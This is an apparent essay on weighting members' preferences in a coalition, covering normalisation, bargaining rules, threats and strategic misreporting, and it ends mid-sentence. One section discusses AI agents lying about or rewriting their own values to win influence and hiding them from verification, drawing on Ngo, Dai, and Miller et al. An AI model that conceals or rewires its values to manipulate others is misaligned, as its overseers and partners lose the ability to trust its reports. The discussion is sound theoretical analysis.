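A small change to the voting-power argument shows what the result needs. When a member may lie, the chance of tipping a decision from B to A depends on the gap it declares, while the benefit depends on the true gap. Averaged over all pairs of options, the product of the two gaps is twice the covariance between the declared and the true utilities:

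covariance = declared standard deviation × true standard deviation × correlation

Variance normalisation fixes the standard deviation of the declared utility function at 1, and the member's report doesn't change the standard deviation of the true one. The member can therefore affect only the correlation between the two functions, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the report is honest.

This derivation makes three assumptions. The member's own report must be small compared with its uncertainty about everyone else's totals. Before reporting, the member must think every pair of options equally likely to be in a near tie, whichever option is ahead. And the rule must give each option the same probability when it calculates the variance. The third assumption requires shared beliefs, because the probabilities in the rule have to match the member's own view of which options are in contention.

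The table shows how member 1 would fare under these assumptions, with the expected benefit of an honest report set to 100 under each rule.

| Member 1 declares | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 105 | 92 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 92 | 80 |

Under range normalisation, a member has an incentive to lie even if it knows nothing about the other members' utilities. Its best report gives 1 to every option it likes more than average and 0 to every option it likes less, which is the same as approval voting with its average utility as the threshold. Member 1's average is 0.53, so it would raise B from 0.6 to 1. In the actual vote, that would have raised B's total to 2.5 and helped B win. Member 1 would have a reason to lower B to 0 only if it knew that A and B were the front-runners.

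### When a member knows the others' utility functions

In the three-project example, each member's utility function is a vector of three numbers, one for how much the member values progress on each project. Member 3's true function is (0, 0, 1). Over the ball of possible outcomes, a function's highest value equals the vector's length and its lowest value is minus that length, so its range is twice the length. If the rule spreads its probabilities evenly in all directions, the standard deviation is also proportional to the length. Both rules therefore rescale every function to length 1 and allow it to point in any direction.

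If everyone is honest, the functions add up to (1, 1, 1) and each member gets 0.577. Suppose instead that member 3 knows the others will submit (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and submits (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707). The squares of its entries are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so this function also has length 1 and neither rule shrinks it. The total is (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), which also has length 1 and is therefore the outcome.

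| | Member 1 gets | Member 2 gets | Member 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Member 3 lies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

Member 3's project now gets half of the effort instead of a third. Member 3 doesn't actually want to hold back the other projects, but claims to because that cancels part of what the others asked for.

This is the best that member 3 can do. The other two functions add up to (1, 1, 0), an arrow of length 1.414 at right angles to the project 3 direction. Adding an arrow of length 1 can turn the total by at most 45 degrees, and an outcome at that angle advances project 3 by 0.707.

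If member 3 had no idea which way the others' total pointed, it could not choose what to cancel. If every direction were equally likely, the average outcome would lie in the direction of whatever function member 3 submitted, so submitting anything other than (0, 0, 1) would only turn that average away from project 3. Member 3 therefore does best by submitting its true function, for the same reason as in the voting-power argument.

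The others may also lie once they learn that member 3 has lied. If member 1 knows about the lie and member 2 stays honest, member 1 can submit a function that almost cancels the sum of the other two. The small remainder then sets the direction of the combined function. Member 1 can get as close as it likes to 0.866, while member 2 falls to about 0.29 and member 3 to about 0.41.

If all three instead exaggerate equally, the outcome stays at 0.577 each, but every member could still gain by exaggerating a little more than the others. The exaggeration stops only when each submits 0.816 for its own project and −0.408 for each of the other two. The three functions then add up to zero, so the coalition is indifferent between advancing all the projects and doing nothing. Armstrong notes that no rule of this general kind is immune to lying unless it makes one member a dictator.

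### Choosing the options and their probabilities

A member that can influence the list of options may not need to lie. Suppose everyone votes honestly, as before, but someone adds an option D to A, B and C. Members 1 and 3 think D is as bad as C, but member 2 thinks it is as far below A as A is below B. This doubles member 2's range, so range normalisation now gives member 2 scores of 0.5 for A, 1 for B, 0.65 for C and 0 for D. A wins by 2.5 to 2.1, although nobody wanted D or changed their mind about A or B. With equal probabilities, variance normalisation also switches the result to A, by 6.16 to 5.40.

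Listing an existing option twice can change the weights under variance normalisation but not under range normalisation. If B is listed as two versions with different letterheads, variance normalisation gives A 5.63 and each version of B 5.38, so A wins. The second B brings most of member 1's and member 3's scores closer to their averages, which lowers their standard deviations and raises their weights. It has the opposite effect on member 2. B still wins under range normalisation, by 2.1 to 2.0, because a duplicate cannot change any member's best or worst option.

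One reply is to assign the probabilities more carefully. If the two versions of B share B's original probability of one third, the variances do not change. This works as long as someone can recognise the duplicates and everyone agrees on the probabilities. If member 1 could persuade the others that B deserved a probability of one half, and A and C a quarter each, A would win just as it does when B appears twice.

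Armstrong describes a version of the problem that is harder to spot. Suppose a coalition has to accept or reject a proposal that one member values at 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. If the two plans are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.5. But the proposal may arrive in blue or black ink, with equal probability, and the coalition could also plan to accept it only if the ink is blue, or only if it is black. There are now four equally likely plans, worth 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their standard deviation is 0.354. The member's weight, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation, rises from 2 to 2.83 because of a detail nobody cares about, while members with no interest in the proposal get no such increase.

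The range is 1 in both cases. Armstrong considers this a serious point against the variance and finds that range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest of the methods he compares, has the best formal properties. But he finds it unclear why the worst possible outcome should affect a member's weight at all, and he suspects that this invites extortion. A commenter on his post objects that finding the best and worst of a vast number of options may be impossible, while a coalition can estimate a variance from a random sample.

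Another difficulty is that the coalition's choices can form a cycle if it rescales the utility functions afresh for every decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove this for any such method. Suppose one member ranks the options C, B, A from best to worst, another ranks them A, C, B, and the third ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, normalisation gives each member's preferred option the same advantage, so the majority wins. The coalition then chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

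They therefore prefer to normalise once, across all the decisions that might come up. This removes the cycles and prevents anyone from changing the weights by adding an option to a particular agenda. It also lets a member have more at stake in some decisions than in others, whereas rescaling each time treats every decision as equally important to everyone.

Rescaling this way requires somebody to know which decisions might come up and how likely they are. The authors reply that they aim to say which choice would be correct, and that a usable procedure is a separate matter. This reply is of limited help to a coalition, which needs a procedure. The three-project coalition could meet the requirement, because the ball contains every outcome it will choose from. The town would have to guess which plans its foundations might consider over the next twenty years.

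The authors suggest using the probabilities a decision-maker has before seeing any evidence, so that the weights do not shift as it learns. These probabilities differ between people, but the authors argue that this adds no new problem, because a group whose members have different beliefs already has trouble forming consistent preferences that respect unanimous agreement, as the disagreement between Alice and Bob about the coloured light showed. That seems right but incomplete, since a dispute about probabilities now also becomes a dispute about whose preferences count for more.

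### Large votes with known front-runners

Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, warned him rather strongly against variance normalisation. Quinn thinks that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs about the result, and that the strategic voting encouraged by quadratic voting is particularly bad. In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits from a fixed budget, so the budget limits the sum of the squares of a voter's scores, much as variance normalisation does.

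Demski says he did not follow all of Quinn's reasoning, but a calculation with more options makes the warning plausible. Suppose there are 50 equally likely options, and an honest member's utilities are evenly spaced from best to worst. After variance normalisation, its best and worst options are 3.4 apart. A strategic member who knows the two front-runners can put one at the top, the other at the bottom and the remaining 48 exactly in the middle. Its front-runners are then 10 apart, so in this contest it has almost as much weight as three honest members, even if they consider one front-runner the best of the 50 options and the other the worst. Under range normalisation it could not outweigh even one such member, because no gap can exceed 1.

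The same lie therefore does more damage under variance normalisation when there are more options. A coalition whose members know little about one another may still prefer variance normalisation, because honesty is then close to each member's best strategy. But members who have worked together for years usually have a good idea of what the others want.

Demski came to think that range normalisation is probably better in practice, partly because it turns into approval voting when people vote strategically, and approval voting is a fairly good system. Pivato's *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013) offers some support, showing that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, approval voting can often find an option whose total utility is at or close to the maximum. The result relies on individual errors averaging out over many voters, so it is weak evidence about a coalition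 of three.

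## Setting the weights by bargaining

Range and variance normalisation set the weights without regard to what the members would do if they formed no coalition. Bargaining theory uses that alternative as the baseline for measuring what each member would gain from a deal. It then compares these gains to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, which determines the weights.

In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) describes the two parts of a bargaining problem. One is the set of utility combinations that the parties can reach by agreeing, including by agreeing to gambles. The other is the disagreement point, the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. Any party can cause disagreement by refusing a deal, so nobody will accept less than they would get at the disagreement point.

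### Two ways to choose the point

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) … (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is party i's utility from the deal and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob are dividing a dollar, value each cent equally and get nothing without a deal, the product is largest at 50 cents each. Multiplying Alice's utility function by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same deal still has the largest product. Adding a constant to her utility function changes u₁ and d₁ equally, so it cancels when d₁ is subtracted from u₁. The rule therefore doesn't require the utility functions to be normalised.

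Nash proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the deal lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all of them get the same.
- Scale invariance: rescaling a utility function does not change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear, but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

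For two parties, the proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Nash's choice is (1, 1). No reachable point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, so Nash's rule would not have chosen (1, 1). The set of options can therefore be enlarged to a symmetric set whose frontier is the line where the utilities add up to 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose (1, 1) from this larger set. The original set also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence the rule must choose it there too.

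That line also gives the weights. In the parties' original units, Nash's choice maximises a weighted sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. In the three-project example, if nobody can achieve anything alone, the members gain 0.577 each and their weights are equal. If member 1 could reach 0.5 without the others, Nash's rule would give the members 0.768, 0.453 and 0.453. Member 1 would then gain 0.268 from joining and the others 0.453 each, so its weight would be 1.69 times theirs.

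Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence in 1975. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the others would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible. They replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom: if new options appear and the other parties' maximum utilities stay the same, a party must not end up worse off.

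Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or gamble among them, and each get 0 without a deal. Both rules choose (0.75, 0.75). Then a new option appears, worth 1 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob. For any utility above 0 that Alice might get, Bob can now have more than before. Yet Nash's rule switches to the new option, which reduces Bob's utility to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 0.769 each.

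The disagreement point can matter more than the choice between the two rules. In an example of Demski's, two dollars are on the ground. You pass one of them first, and if you leave it, I can take both. With a disagreement point of zero for each of us, Nash's rule gives us a dollar each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives me $1.33 because I could have had $2. If the disagreement point is instead what each of us can secure alone, which is a dollar, both rules give us a dollar each.

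Nash also meant his rule as a prediction, and a game that Kıbrıs describes gives some support for that. Two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and delay makes it worth less to them. As they become more patient, their agreement approaches Nash's solution.

### Why caution costs money

Alice and Bob may value money differently. Suppose a share x is worth x^g₁ to Alice and a share y is worth y^g₂ to Bob, where neither exponent is above 1. Nash's rule maximises x^g₁(1 − x)^g₂, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

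g₁/x = g₂/(1 − x), so x = g₁/(g₁ + g₂)

If Alice's exponent is one half and Bob's is 1, she gets a third of the dollar. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her 38 cents.

An exponent below 1 means that Alice is risk-averse: she would accept less than 50 cents for certain instead of a coin toss for the dollar. At an even split, she would risk about a 1% chance of losing the deal to get one more cent, while Bob would risk about 2%, so he can push harder. Nash's rule gives her 33 cents and him 67, the split at which each would risk about 1.5% for another cent.

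Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally in 1981 that under both rules, when the parties are dividing something without risk, a party does better if its opponent becomes more risk-averse. A coalition that uses either rule therefore gives its more cautious members less of what they want, although caution has no obvious bearing on what anyone deserves. Caution also resembles a lack of status. Kıbrıs describes a version of Nash's rule that raises each party's gain to a power representing its bargaining power. Halving Alice's bargaining power relative to Bob's changes the split of the dollar in the same way as halving the exponent in her utility function.

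The theorem compares two people, one of whom is more cautious than the other about every possible gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that it fails if we exempt only gambles involving very bad outcomes. A party's attitude to ending up with nothing matters most. Suppose Carol needs 50 cents for a bus fare and has no use for more. She values a coin toss between 25 and 75 cents at 37.5 cents, while Alice values it at 47, so Carol is more cautious about that gamble. But Carol values a toss between nothing and 50 cents at 25 cents, twice as much as Alice does. When each bargains with Bob, Nash's rule gives Carol 50 cents and Alice 33.

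Risk aversion can even help a party in bargaining. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal at all, such as a joint venture that could fail. A cautious partner has to be offered better terms to join, as compensation for the risk. Martin Osborne found a similar reversal in a model where the parties bargain by holding out and are unsure of each other's attitudes to risk. In that model, someone may want to seem more risk-averse than they are.

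### Declaring a utility function to the arbitrator

When caution does cost Alice money, she has a reason to hide it. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Each party declares a utility function, and Nash's rule divides a single good according to the declarations. Gómez (2003) summarises the result in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*: if the rule excludes risk-seeking functions, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse function allowed, whatever the other declares. Alice's share, g₁/(g₁ + g₂), rises with her declared exponent for every value of Bob's, so she declares 1 and gets 50 cents.

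Bob's honest report was already 1, so only Alice lies. Gómez describes this as an unfair advantage for whoever has more room to exaggerate, but one could also say that the lie removes a penalty Alice should never have faced.

Gómez doubts that people who are willing to lie would tell only risk-averse lies. He lets them declare any increasing function. If the declarations give a set of utilities that Nash's rule is not designed for, a coin toss decides which party gets everything. No single declaration is best against every declaration the other party could make. Any division that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing only their own declaration. With their true exponents of one half and 1, Alice could end up with anything from 25 to 50 cents.

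Whoever commits first has the advantage. Bob can declare that 75 cents is only half as good to him as the whole dollar. Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of the highest utility it declares, so Alice must either let Bob have 75 cents or declare utilities that trigger the toss. The 25 cents left for her is worth exactly as much to her as the toss.

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel showed that one equilibrium of the declaration game is the division the parties would reach if each had the same amount of money and bought the goods at prices that clear the market.

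Suppose there is one litre of wine and one kilo of cheese. Alice's true utility from W litres and C kilos is W^¾C^¼, and Bob's is W^¼C^¾. The market prices are equal, and Alice buys three quarters of the wine and a quarter of the cheese. In the declaration game, they can reach the same division if both declare the utility W + C, which values a litre of wine the same as a kilo of cheese. Bob's declared utility for everything is then 2, and Nash's rule guarantees him at least 1, whatever Alice declares. Alice's litres and kilos can therefore add up to at most 1, and her best division within that limit is three quarters of the wine and a quarter of the cheese. Bob faces the same limit. Many divisions tie under these declarations, so Sobel's game also lets the parties say how to break ties.

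The market division depends on how Alice and Bob rank bundles of wine and cheese, but not on how they feel about risk, so in this equilibrium being cautious no longer puts either of them at a disadvantage. However, they have to find the right prices, and Gómez notes that Sobel also found other kinds of equilibria.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result beyond two people dividing private goods to groups of any size and to public goods, which everyone shares, like the town's river. With a public good, each party in effect pays its own price per unit, chosen so that everyone wants the same amount and the prices add up to the cost. Some of these results need an extra assumption, such as that everyone prefers a little of every good to none of one of them. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, also finds the equal-income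 market division among the equilibria when the rule adds up range-normalised utility functions. The choice between bargaining and range normalisation may therefore matter less when everyone distorts their utility function than when members are honest.

### Threats

Suppose, in an example from Demski, that you and I are splitting a dollar, and I can also destroy $20 of your money at no cost to myself. If we fail to agree, I get nothing and you lose $20. Compared with that outcome, a deal that gives me x dollars gains me x and you 21 − x, since you also keep your $20. Nash's rule maximizes the product of our gains, x(21 − x), which is still rising when x reaches 1, so I get the whole dollar. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of us the same fraction of our largest possible gain, which is 1 for me and 21 for you. Setting x/1 equal to (21 − x)/21 gives me 21/22 of the dollar, or about $0.95.

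| Amount I can destroy | My share under Nash | My share under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.60 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| $20 | $1.00 | $0.95 |

Even a threat to destroy one dollar wins everything under Nash's rule. With the $20 threat, the implied weights are 1 for me and 1/20 for you. If you could also pay me out of your own money, you would hand over the dollar and another $9.50 under both rules.

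Carrying out a threat usually costs something. If destroying your money cost me c, my share under Nash's rule would fall by c/2 until it reached an even split at c = $20, ignoring the one-dollar limit. My share thus grows with the difference between the harm to you and the cost to me. The rule also assumes that I would carry out the threat, though I would have good reason not to once the talks had failed.

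One way to exclude such threats is to require the disagreement point to be an equilibrium without bargaining, so that each of us is doing what suits us best given what the other does. If destroying your money cost me even a cent, I wouldn't do it, and we would split the dollar evenly. But the arbitrator has to know my preferences. I could claim that I enjoy destroying your money by slightly more than it costs me. The arbitrator would then conclude that I would destroy it if we didn't bargain, and I would get the dollar. If the arbitrator could detect lies, I might still try to make myself enjoy destroying your money.

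Another candidate is the most that each party can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. This doesn't help you, because you cannot stop me, so the most you can guarantee yourself is a loss of $20. A third candidate is the average result if a randomly chosen party decided alone. If I were honest, I would take the dollar when chosen, so I would pose no threat. But if I claimed to enjoy the destruction, your expected result would fall to a loss of $9.50, and Nash's rule would again give me everything.

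Equal division is harder to manipulate. If we are dividing a single dollar and start from 50 cents each, neither of us can gain by bargaining, and threats and attitudes to risk make no difference. But someone has to decide what gets divided, including whether your $20 does.

### Weighting by power

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts that power should count. He argues that compromises have to reflect it, because a party that expects to win a fight will refuse a deal that offers less than it expects to get by fighting. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so a side with an 80% chance of winning has a disagreement point of 80.

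Both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting because some parts of nature matter much more to one than to the other. In Tomasik's illustration, if the welfarists get A, the ecologists can get 100 − A²/100. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, Nash's rule gives the welfarists 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9, compared with 20 and 80 from fighting. This outcome implies giving the ecologists' utility only 1.5 times the weight of the welfarists', even though the ecologists are four times as likely to win.

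Tomasik also considers weighting each faction in proportion to its power. He says this seems right in some cases, though bargaining leverage can shift the result. Such weights may not keep both sides in the coalition. Here, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the ecologists 98.4 and the welfarists 12.5, and the welfarists would rather take their 20% chance of winning.

Demski objects that bargaining rewards the capacity to harm. If one person can take everything another has, then under Nash's rule, whatever the victim keeps counts as a gain from the deal. Animals would get little weight under such a rule because they can harm humans far less than humans can harm them. Tomasik concedes that we may dislike this result but sees no way to avoid it.

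However, his argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Because either side can walk away, the ecologists must get at least 80 and the welfarists at least 20. Any deal on the frontier that gives the welfarists between 20 and 44.7 meets both conditions, and the argument gives no reason to favour the stronger party within that range. Nor does it justify making concessions to threats that the stronger party would not want to carry out. The case is harder if the ecologists really would fight, because they would not join a coalition that ignored their chance of winning, even though such a coalition might be fairer.

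### When a subgroup would leave

In a coalition of more than two members, a deal that gives every member more than their disagreement point may still not hold. Tomasik notes that some members could leave together. The core of a cooperative game is the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off by breaking away.

Suppose that in the three-project example one member alone can do nothing, but any two who leave have 0.6 units of effort between them, compared with 1 for the full group. With equal weights, each project gets a third of the effort. Any pair's projects then get two thirds in total, which is more than 0.6, so nobody leaves. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the projects of members 2 and 3 get only a sixth each. These two could leave and put 0.3 into each of their projects, so this outcome is not in the core.

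If any pair could get 0.8 on its own, no weights would hold the coalition together. Each pair would need at least 0.8 to stay. Since each member belongs to two of the three pairs, the members would need at least 1.2 in total, and there is only 1. Some pair could therefore always do better by leaving, and the excluded member could then try to tempt one of the pair away with a better offer. Tomasik points out that the core is never empty in a convex game, in which a member adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Here that would require a pair to get no more than 0.5 on its own. He doubts that real situations always meet this condition.

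Nash's rule can choose an outcome outside the core even when the core is not empty, because the disagreement point reflects only what happens if the whole negotiation fails. Suppose members 1 and 2 work well together and could have 0.8 on their own, while neither could achieve anything with only member 3. Every member's disagreement point is still zero, so Nash's rule gives each project a third of the effort, and members 1 and 2 leave. To keep them, the coalition must give member 3's project at most a fifth of the effort. If members 1 and 2 split the rest equally, each needs at least 1.41 times member 3's weight.

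## Changing one's values instead of lying about them

The lies described so far work only because the coalition relies on what its members say they value. If it could inspect their values, it would catch member 3 pretending to want the other two projects held back. But if member 3 had really come to want this, it would pass the inspection and gain as much influence as it did by lying when there was no inspection.

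Much of the discussion about changing one's values to gain influence concerns AI systems, because other agents may be able to read a program's code but nobody can inspect a trustee's mind this way.

### Proving what one values

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that agents have a problem if they want to merge into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, because each can lie about its own. The computer engineer Wei Dai responded with a procedure called secure joint construction, an idea he credits to Tim Freeman. Agent A tells agent B its code, and both monitor the construction of a new agent that runs this code. A then gives the new agent everything it owns and shuts down. B knows what code the new agent runs because it watched the construction.

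Agents can use the same procedure to merge. They bargain over a joint decision procedure, build one successor that follows it, and hand over their resources. Dai has also described this as a game in which each player sends a program to a construction service. The service builds one machine for every distinct program it receives, and any player can let a machine move on its behalf. Suppose the players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both can send a program that cooperates if everyone has sent it and handed over control, and defects otherwise. A player who keeps control then faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

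Ngo objected that A could change its values before proving anything. Suppose A tells B that it should get more of a cake because it gets very angry without cake. This is a lie, but A can use secure joint construction to replace itself with an agent that really does get angry. B checks the new agent's code, confirms this and has a reason to offer more cake. B can verify the new agent's values this way, but not what A valued before it had something to gain by changing.

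Dai replied that the parties should try to establish what each agent really valued, perhaps from records of how it was trained. They should base the merger on those values rather than on the agents' current utility functions, even if they can observe the current ones correctly. Some proposed rules use a member's original values as a baseline for this reason. Dai thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess about another's real values.

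Ngo doubted this, because if both agents are equally intelligent, the one hiding its values is as capable as the one trying to uncover them. B could look at how A behaved when it was less intelligent, but would struggle to tell whether A had sincerely changed since then or had just become better at hiding what it wanted. He added that the construction procedure is unnecessary if B can work out A's real values and doesn't help if B can't.

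The first half of that seems too strong. Even if B knows exactly what A values, A may break their agreement. A jointly built successor can prevent this, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. The second half looks right if B wants the procedure to reveal A's original values.

Another suggestion in the discussion was that AIs might learn to reveal their internals in a way that others can verify, on condition that the others do the same. This would expose a lie, but A could still change its values before revealing its internals. To prevent that, A would have to reveal its history as well, or reveal its internals before it knew it would be bargaining with B.

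### What a strategy-proof rule prevents

A coalition that cannot tell its members' old values from new ones could look for a rule that gives no member a reason to change their values. A strategy-proof rule, under which members never gain by misreporting their values, also gives them no reason to change those values just to influence the result.

Let f(U, R) be the outcome when a member declares the utility function U and the others' declarations are R. If the member's true function is U, strategy-proofness requires that for any other function V,

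U(f(U, R)) ≥ U(f(V, R))

The left side is what the member gets by being honest, and the right side is what it gets by falsely declaring V. If the member really adopts V and declares it honestly, the rule receives the same declarations as it did with the lie, so it chooses the same outcome, f(V, R). The member judges the change by its original function, U, so by the inequality, it cannot gain.

In the simple case of a majority vote between two plans, a member that prefers plan A can only hurt A's chances by voting for plan B. The vote has the same effect whether the member is lying about its preference or has actually come to prefer B.

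Conversely, if a member benefits from lying about its values under some rule, it can get the same outcome from the coalition by adopting the values it would have declared. It then benefits from the change too, unless the new values harm it too much elsewhere. Since lies can work against range normalisation, variance normalisation and Nash's bargaining rule, a member might also consider adopting the values it would falsely declare under those rules.

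However, the inequality assumes that the other members' declarations and the options stay the same, and a real change of values can alter both. Suppose member 1 prefers plan A, while members 2 and 3 slightly prefer plan B, so B would win by two votes to one. Member 1 then comes to hate B so much that it would wreck the building site if B won. The other two see this and vote for A, because they prefer A to B with a wrecked site. The majority vote is still strategy-proof and everyone has voted honestly, but member 1 has gained because its new values made a threat credible.

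Changing its values can also help an agent join a coalition. If the town's coalition admits only foundations that care at least a little about the library, the river trustees have a reason to start caring about it, even if the coalition uses a strategy-proof rule. Their new values may also affect how lenders, builders and donors treat them outside the coalition. A decision rule cannot remove these incentives because they don't depend on how the coalition decides.

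### The cost of actually changing

Unlike a liar, a member that has really changed also acts on its new values wherever the coalition isn't in control. If the effects simply add up, the net gain from changing U to V is

[U(coalition's choice after V) − U(coalition's choice after U)] − [U(own choices under U) − U(own choices under V)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the coalition's choice, and the second is the loss from the member's other choices. Every term uses the original function, U.

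In the three-project example with normalised utility functions, member 3 did best by declaring (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707), which raised its project's progress from 0.577 to 0.707. Suppose that member 3 also has its own supply of effort, as large as the coalition's, and cares about total progress on project 3. With its original values, it would put all of this effort into project 3 and advance the project by 1. If it adopted the declared values as its own, it would use half of the effort to set the other projects back and advance project 3 by only 0.707. The change would therefore reduce the progress from its own effort by 0.293, while increasing the progress from the coalition's effort by only 0.130.

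A smaller change, which leaves it disliking the other projects about a fifth as much as it likes its own, does pay:

| Member 3's new values | Gain in the coalition | Loss outside it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.18, −0.18, 0.97) | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707) | 0.130 | 0.293 | −0.163 |

However much effort member 3 controls on its own, it benefits from some small change to its values. Halving a small change roughly halves the gain in the coalition but cuts the loss outside it to about a quarter. The loss shrinks faster because member 3 was already using its own effort in the best way, and a plan slightly different from the best one is almost as good.

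*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player gains from having preferences that differ at least somewhat from its real payoffs, because of how its opponents respond. A strategy-proof rule is an exception if changing the player's preferences can affect only the rule's decisions, because the rule's response never benefits the player.

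Other members can lose much more. If member 3 could get away with lying, it would tell the full lie, and members 1 and 2 would each lose 0.077. If inspections led it to make a smaller but real change to its values instead, they would each lose 0.035 from the coalition's choice and another 0.183 because member 3 would use some of its own effort against them. A coalition that detects lies but responds to changed values can therefore be worse for its honest members than one that cannot detect lies.

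Member 3 could avoid most of its own loss by appointing a representative who has the new values and controls only its dealings with the coalition. For example, the town's river trustees would have done better to send a zealot to the meeting than to let zealots run the whole foundation. This works only if the coalition looks at the representative's values rather than those of the member who made the appointment.

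### Preferences that pay because others can see them

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone considered self-modifying programs. In 1960, Thomas Schelling described how people can gain by committing to actions they would otherwise have no reason to take, because others respond to the commitment. A preference can serve as such a commitment. For example, others may avoid provoking someone known to enjoy revenge, even if taking revenge would leave that person poorer.

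Much of this work replaces deliberate choice with evolution. People act on their preferences, but material payoffs, such as money or food, determine which preferences spread. The payoffs correspond to an agent's original utility function, and the preferences to its new one. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), Robert Frank showed in 1987 that the ability to commit oneself, and to identify others who have committed themselves, is a key part of evolutionary success.

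The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether others can identify an agent's values. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of $100. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, so a proposer who knows this and also wants money will offer $1. Suppose the responder comes to hate offers below $40 so much that it would rather have nothing. If the proposer can see this, it offers $40, since keeping $60 is better than keeping nothing. The responder then gets $39 more, which is a gain by its original values.

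If the proposer can't see the change, it still offers a dollar, and the responder refuses and loses the dollar it would otherwise have had. A small chance of recognition makes up for this loss. If the proposer recognises the change with probability p, the responder expects 40p dollars, which is more than a dollar whenever p is above 2.5%.

Even if proposers couldn't tell which responders had changed their values, they might start offering everyone $40 if enough had changed. Offering $40 leaves the proposer with $60 for certain, while offering a dollar leaves it with $99 if the responder accepts. The higher offer is better once more than about 39% of responders would refuse a dollar. But responders who had not changed would then receive $40 too, so no individual responder has a reason to change.

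Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied this difference in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), using a general model where individuals meet at random to play a two-person game. When players cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. Every strict equilibrium, where such a change would lower the player's payoff, is stable.

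For outcomes in which players do not randomise, these conclusions mostly still hold if players can occasionally observe each other's preferences. But Dekel and colleagues note that any chance of observation, however small, can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. Even if its members' values are hard to see, a coalition therefore can't assume that they have nothing to gain from changing them.

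Observation may also be unreliable. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that evolution shapes both the signals people give off and the link between those signals and their emotions. In its model, preferences evolve together with the ability to detect them and the ability to deceive others about them. This resembles the contest between hiding and detecting values that Ngo expects among AIs, and gives some support to his doubts about relying on detection alone.

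A preference that earns a player money in the ultimatum game may lose it money in other games. Suppose the responder comes to hate all divisions that leave anyone with less than 40%, including those it proposes itself. If it then divided $100 in a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, it would give away $40 instead of keeping everything. That loss is more than the $39 it gained as a responder. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* cites a 2006 study by Güth and Napel of how preferences evolve when people have the same preferences in both games.

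### When both sides harden

The proposer can change its values too. If it comes to hate keeping less than 70%, while the responder hates getting less than 40%, no division satisfies both and they get nothing. If the proposer changes first and the responder can see this, the responder should insist on no more than 30%. If the responder changes first, the proposer does best to keep its original values and offer 40%. Both therefore have a reason to change early, but they risk doing so at the same time.

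*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a similar problem, in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both would, they can't agree and get nothing.

Suppose two flexible agents would split the money evenly. The table shows what each type receives:

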